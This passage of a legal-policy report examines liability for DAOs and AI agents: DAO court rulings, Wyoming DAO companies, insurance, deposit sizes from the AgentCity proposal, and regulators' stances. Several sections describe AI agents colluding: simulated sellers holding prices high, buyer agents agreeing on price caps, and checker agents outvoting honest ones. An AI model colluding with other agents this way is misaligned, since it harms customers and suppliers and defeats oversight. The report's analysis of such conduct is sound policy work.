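The DAO never responded, but other groups argued on its behalf that software and a scattered set of token holders could not be a defendant. Judge William Orrick disagreed because, under California law, people who share a common purpose and act under a common name can be an unincorporated association if fairness requires treating them as one. The token holders had a name, a treasury and a voting procedure, so the CFTC could sue them as a group. In June 2023, the judge ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and stop trading, and ordered its website shut down.

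The court ruled against the DAO but did not decide whether each voter owed the money. In its earlier settlement with the founders, the CFTC had taken the harsher position that everyone who had voted was a member who could be personally liable. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger objected that this position had no basis in the law the agency enforces and would discourage people from taking part in governance.

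Two other California rulings relied on partnership law. If people carry on a business together for profit, they can be partners without intending to be, and each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts.

| Case | Who counted as a member or partner | Position of someone who only voted |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC v. Ooki DAO (2022–23) | Token holders who had voted, in the CFTC's view | A member, but the court did not rule on personal liability |
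| Sarcuni v. bZx DAO (2023) | Holders of tokens that carried voting rights | Possibly a partner, even without voting |
| Samuels v. Lido DAO (2024) | Investors alleged to have played a meaningful part in running the DAO | Depends on what else they did |

The Sarcuni case concerned the Ooki DAO project under its earlier name. Users had lost $1.7 million of the roughly $55 million that a thief took in 2021. In the Lido case, the judge let claims proceed against three large investors but dismissed those against a fourth because the complaint did not show that it had taken part in governance. Both courts decided only whether the cases could continue, so neither made a final ruling that anyone was a partner.

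Someone with 0.01 per cent of the bZx tokens could, as a partner, owe the full $1.7 million rather than a proportional share of $170, and would then have to seek contributions from the other partners, many of them anonymous. Under the CFTC's theory, the safest choice for a small holder is never to vote, which leaves decisions to the largest holders. The Lido approach is fairer because liability depends on how much influence a person had. A principal whose AI agent votes with tokens would probably be treated as if they had voted in person, since the agent is legally a tool.

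Registering a DAO as a company avoids much of this risk, because members can normally lose only what they put in. Wyoming has allowed DAOs to register as limited liability companies since July 2021. The DAO has to identify its smart contracts and keep a registered agent in the state, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for it. Since 2024, Wyoming has also offered a non-profit form for groups with at least 100 members.

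Jurist's commentary describes a 1986 book in which the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that gradually replaced all its people with machines. Wyoming comes close to this by letting smart contracts do much of the management of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). Its law gives claimants somewhere to serve a lawsuit but limits their claims to the DAO's own assets. If a DAO with $20,000 causes $1 million of damage, the victims may recover only 2% of their losses.

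### Strict liability, licences and insurance

Some proposals would make principals strictly liable for their agents, meaning that principals would pay for any harm their agents caused, even if the principals had not been careless. In the hedge case, the neighbour could claim from the landlord without investigating the software. The rule also gives principals a reason to set tight limits on their agents, and principals are the ones who benefit from the agents' work.

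Strict liability can be unfair to a principal who took every reasonable precaution but whose agent was misled by a dishonest seller's text. A right to recover the money from that seller, or from a developer who supplied a defective model, would reduce the unfairness. The bigger practical weakness is that strict liability cannot make an insolvent or unknown principal pay. A principal with only $5,000 can lose no more than that, whether their agent causes $10,000 of damage or $1 million.

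Licensed intermediaries could cover part of this gap. Britain already requires companies that start payments from a customer's bank account at the customer's request to be authorised and to hold insurance or a comparable guarantee. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer and then claims from any intermediary that was at fault. The same rule for agents would let a customer recover the money without first proving which company had failed. But it would cover only payments that go through a licensed firm, and if licences are expensive, a few large firms could decide which agents may trade.

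The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is already applying existing licensing rules to agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms whose agents start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investments must work out which of these activities need authorisation. Some products may need it at launch, and others may need it later as they develop.

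Compulsory insurance would pay victims even when the principal has no money, as it does for car accidents. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $50,000 claim. Expected claims are then $50 per agent per year, or $500,000 in total. But if all 10,000 use the same model and a faulty update makes each of them cause a $50,000 claim, the total is $500 million, a thousand times the expected amount. Insurers would need to limit how many agents using one model they cover, or buy protection against such an event.

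Businesses' existing insurance policies may not cover agents. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Compulsory insurance also does not help a victim who cannot identify the agent. In many countries, motor insurers pay for a fund that compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund, financed by a levy on marketplaces and wallet companies, could have paid for the hedge.

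### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit works without finding the principal, because the money is already there. *AgentCity*, a proposal for governing markets of agents through smart contracts, includes one of the more detailed calculations. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, reason that a deposit *D* deters cheating when

*q* × *f* × *D* > *G*,

where *q* is the chance of catching the cheat, *f* is the share of the deposit that a caught cheat forfeits, and *G* is what cheating would gain. Their main example uses a gain of $100,000, an 80.5 per cent chance of detection and the loss of about a third of the deposit. The deposit then has to be about $376,000, or 3.76 times the gain.

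The other rows in this table apply the same formula to different assumptions.

| Chance of detection | Share forfeited | Deposit needed to deter a $100,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80.5% | 33% | $376,000 |
| 80.5% | All | $124,000 |
| 48% | 33% | $631,000 |
| 10% | 33% | $3.03 million |
| 0% | Any | No deposit is large enough |

Ruan and Zhang's 80.5 per cent detection rate rests on assumptions rather than measurements. They assume that three checkers review the work, each honest checker has an even chance of noticing a subtle manipulation, and 12 per cent of agents are willing to collude. If the checkers all make the same mistakes, detection falls to 48 per cent. Language models often share errors, so the lower figure may be closer to the truth when all three checkers use similar models. If two of the three collude, they can outvote the honest one and the cheat escapes.

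Taking the whole deposit would cut the amount needed by two-thirds. A wrongful penalty would cost an honest agent's owner about $124,000 either way. Honest agents that aren't wrongly penalised get their deposits back, so their only cost is what the money could have earned elsewhere. At 10 per cent a year, locking up $376,000 for a day costs about $103. That may be acceptable for a $100,000 job, but few small operators have $376,000 to spare. The much smaller deposits in Ruan and Zhang's prototype would deter only someone who stood to gain less than about ten cents.

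A deposit that deters fraud may still be too small to compensate the victim. Under the same assumptions, a $376 deposit would deter an agent's owner from cheating for a $100 gain. If the cheating causes $10,000 of damage, the forfeited third of the deposit is only $124. *AgentCity* would also divide forfeited money between a treasury and an insurance pool, so the victim would have to claim from the pool. In the hedge case, nobody stood to gain from the wrong address. A deposit might have encouraged the landlord to check it, but an overseer would have to base the amount on the possible damage instead of the possible gain.

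### Whether accountable owners make a safe market

*AgentCity* describes a market that combines a deposit scheme with rules that agents propose and vote on. These rules become smart contracts, and other software carries out the work within them. A panel of people settles disputes. Every agent is linked to a human owner, who loses money when the agent misbehaves. Ruan and Zhang claim that the whole market will come to serve human interests "without top-down rules" if each agent serves its owner and most owners act in good faith.

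They have not yet shown that this works. Their paper describes the experiments as in progress and lists as a limitation that all its claims are hypotheses. The main experiment will put 200 agents in a simulated economy for 200 rounds and compare the full system with three weaker versions. A fixed program will stand in for the human panel, so the experiment cannot show how real owners respond to losing money or how real judges handle a difficult dispute.

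Even after a successful experiment, the claim might still have another weakness, because some harms do not come from any one agent. Suppose 300 people each ask an agent to phone the same public library once a day to confirm its opening hours. Every owner wants accurate information, and every agent does what its owner asked. If each call takes two minutes, the library loses ten hours of staff time a day. Holding each owner accountable for the two minutes their agent used would hardly change anyone's behaviour.

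The simulated sellers that kept their prices high without communicating are a more serious example. Each agent served its owner well by raising the owner's profits. But customers who still bought paid 33 cents more per item, or about $27 in total for every 100 possible customers, and others bought nothing. Making the agents more loyal to their owners would not have helped, because their loyalty kept prices high.

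Market-wide rules can deal with some of these harms. The library could limit automated calls and publish its hours in a form that software can read, and a competition authority could investigate the prices. *AgentCity* could adopt such rules, since its agents can vote on them and its human panel can step in. But the voting agents belong to the sellers and callers, and the library and the customers may have no vote. The design also starts from human-written rules that agents cannot change, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it needs no top-down rules. Accountable owners would make it much easier to collect damages after an agent cheats, but would not necessarily make the market as a whole safe.

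### Purchasing agents that fix prices

Buyers' agents can also collude. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a company tells its agent to find the lowest price, and the agent agrees with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. The company could face an antitrust investigation and a separate dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement.

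US antitrust law bans agreements that restrain trade, and buyers who agree on a maximum price are usually breaking it. Companies that respond to one another's prices without agreeing to anything are generally acting legally, so the simulated sellers who never communicated might be too. Agents that exchanged messages about a price cap would leave evidence of an agreement.

It is less clear that the agreement would count as the companies' own. Courts look for a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and the managers may have known nothing about it. *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972) suggests that ignorance may not be much of a defence. A human purchasing agent at a Portland hotel had joined in pressuring suppliers, against company policy and the instructions he had been given. The Ninth Circuit still held Hilton criminally liable because he had acted within the scope of his job. A court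 could extend this reasoning to software, but it would first have to either accept that a program can enter a conspiracy or treat the program's messages as the company's own.

Private claimants in US antitrust cases can recover three times their loss, and each conspirator can be liable for the whole amount. If four companies' agents cost suppliers $1 million, one company could owe $3 million, with no right under federal law to make the other three contribute. Its contract with the AI supplier might limit the supplier's liability to a year's fees. A buyer should negotiate that limit before letting an agent message competitors' agents, or not allow those messages at all.

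European law puts more weight on what a company knew. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the operator of a booking system told travel agencies that it would cap their online discounts. The EU's highest court held that national courts could presume that agencies had joined the scheme if they knew of the message and did not object. Under a similar approach, a company that read its agent's messages would have to object promptly to a discount cap, while one that never looked might be harder to hold liable. Lawmakers could remove this reason not to look by requiring companies to keep and review their agents' messages.

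Since January 2026, California has banned using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and has made it easier to bring such a case to court. The law still requires an agreement, so it does not clearly cover two agents that keep prices high by watching each other.

### Where lawmakers and regulators stand

Lawmakers are still asking who is behind an agent's payment. At a US House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 September 2026, Heath Tarbert of the stablecoin issuer Circle said that agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026), members pressed Circle on how smart contracts settle payments and what identity checks apply when software starts them. Circle has a commercial interest in the answers, since agents that pay in USDC use its product.

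PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that on 16 November, financial officials on opposite sides of the world raised two similar concerns: how financial institutions can remain accountable for their own agents, and how they can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. The first is easier to address, because a bank controls its own software and already answers to a regulator. The second depends on information that only the customer or the agent's operator may have.

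Britain has gone further in setting out what it expects. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that the FCA would rely on existing rules, including one that makes named senior managers answerable for parts of a firm's business. In October 2026, the regulator announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Its November guidance, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

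Pinsent Masons quotes Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, as saying that current frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human approval of every action is unlikely to be realistic. Burges Salmon quotes her listing liability for erroneous or fraudulent transactions among the biggest issues for regulation and industry standards. Addleshaw Goddard summarises a UK report which says that firms need to know who authorised an agent and what it may do, but notes that the UK has no definition of an agent's identity.

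*The Future of Agentic AI*, from the DRCF, a group of four UK regulators that includes the FCA, describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI as an agent acting for its users. UETA's drafters called such software a tool, which makes it simple to hold the user responsible. Regulators can recognise that agents make more decisions than older software and still hold the user responsible. If the law treated an agent as a separate party, its user could argue that the agent alone was to blame, and a claimant would be left suing software with no money of its own.
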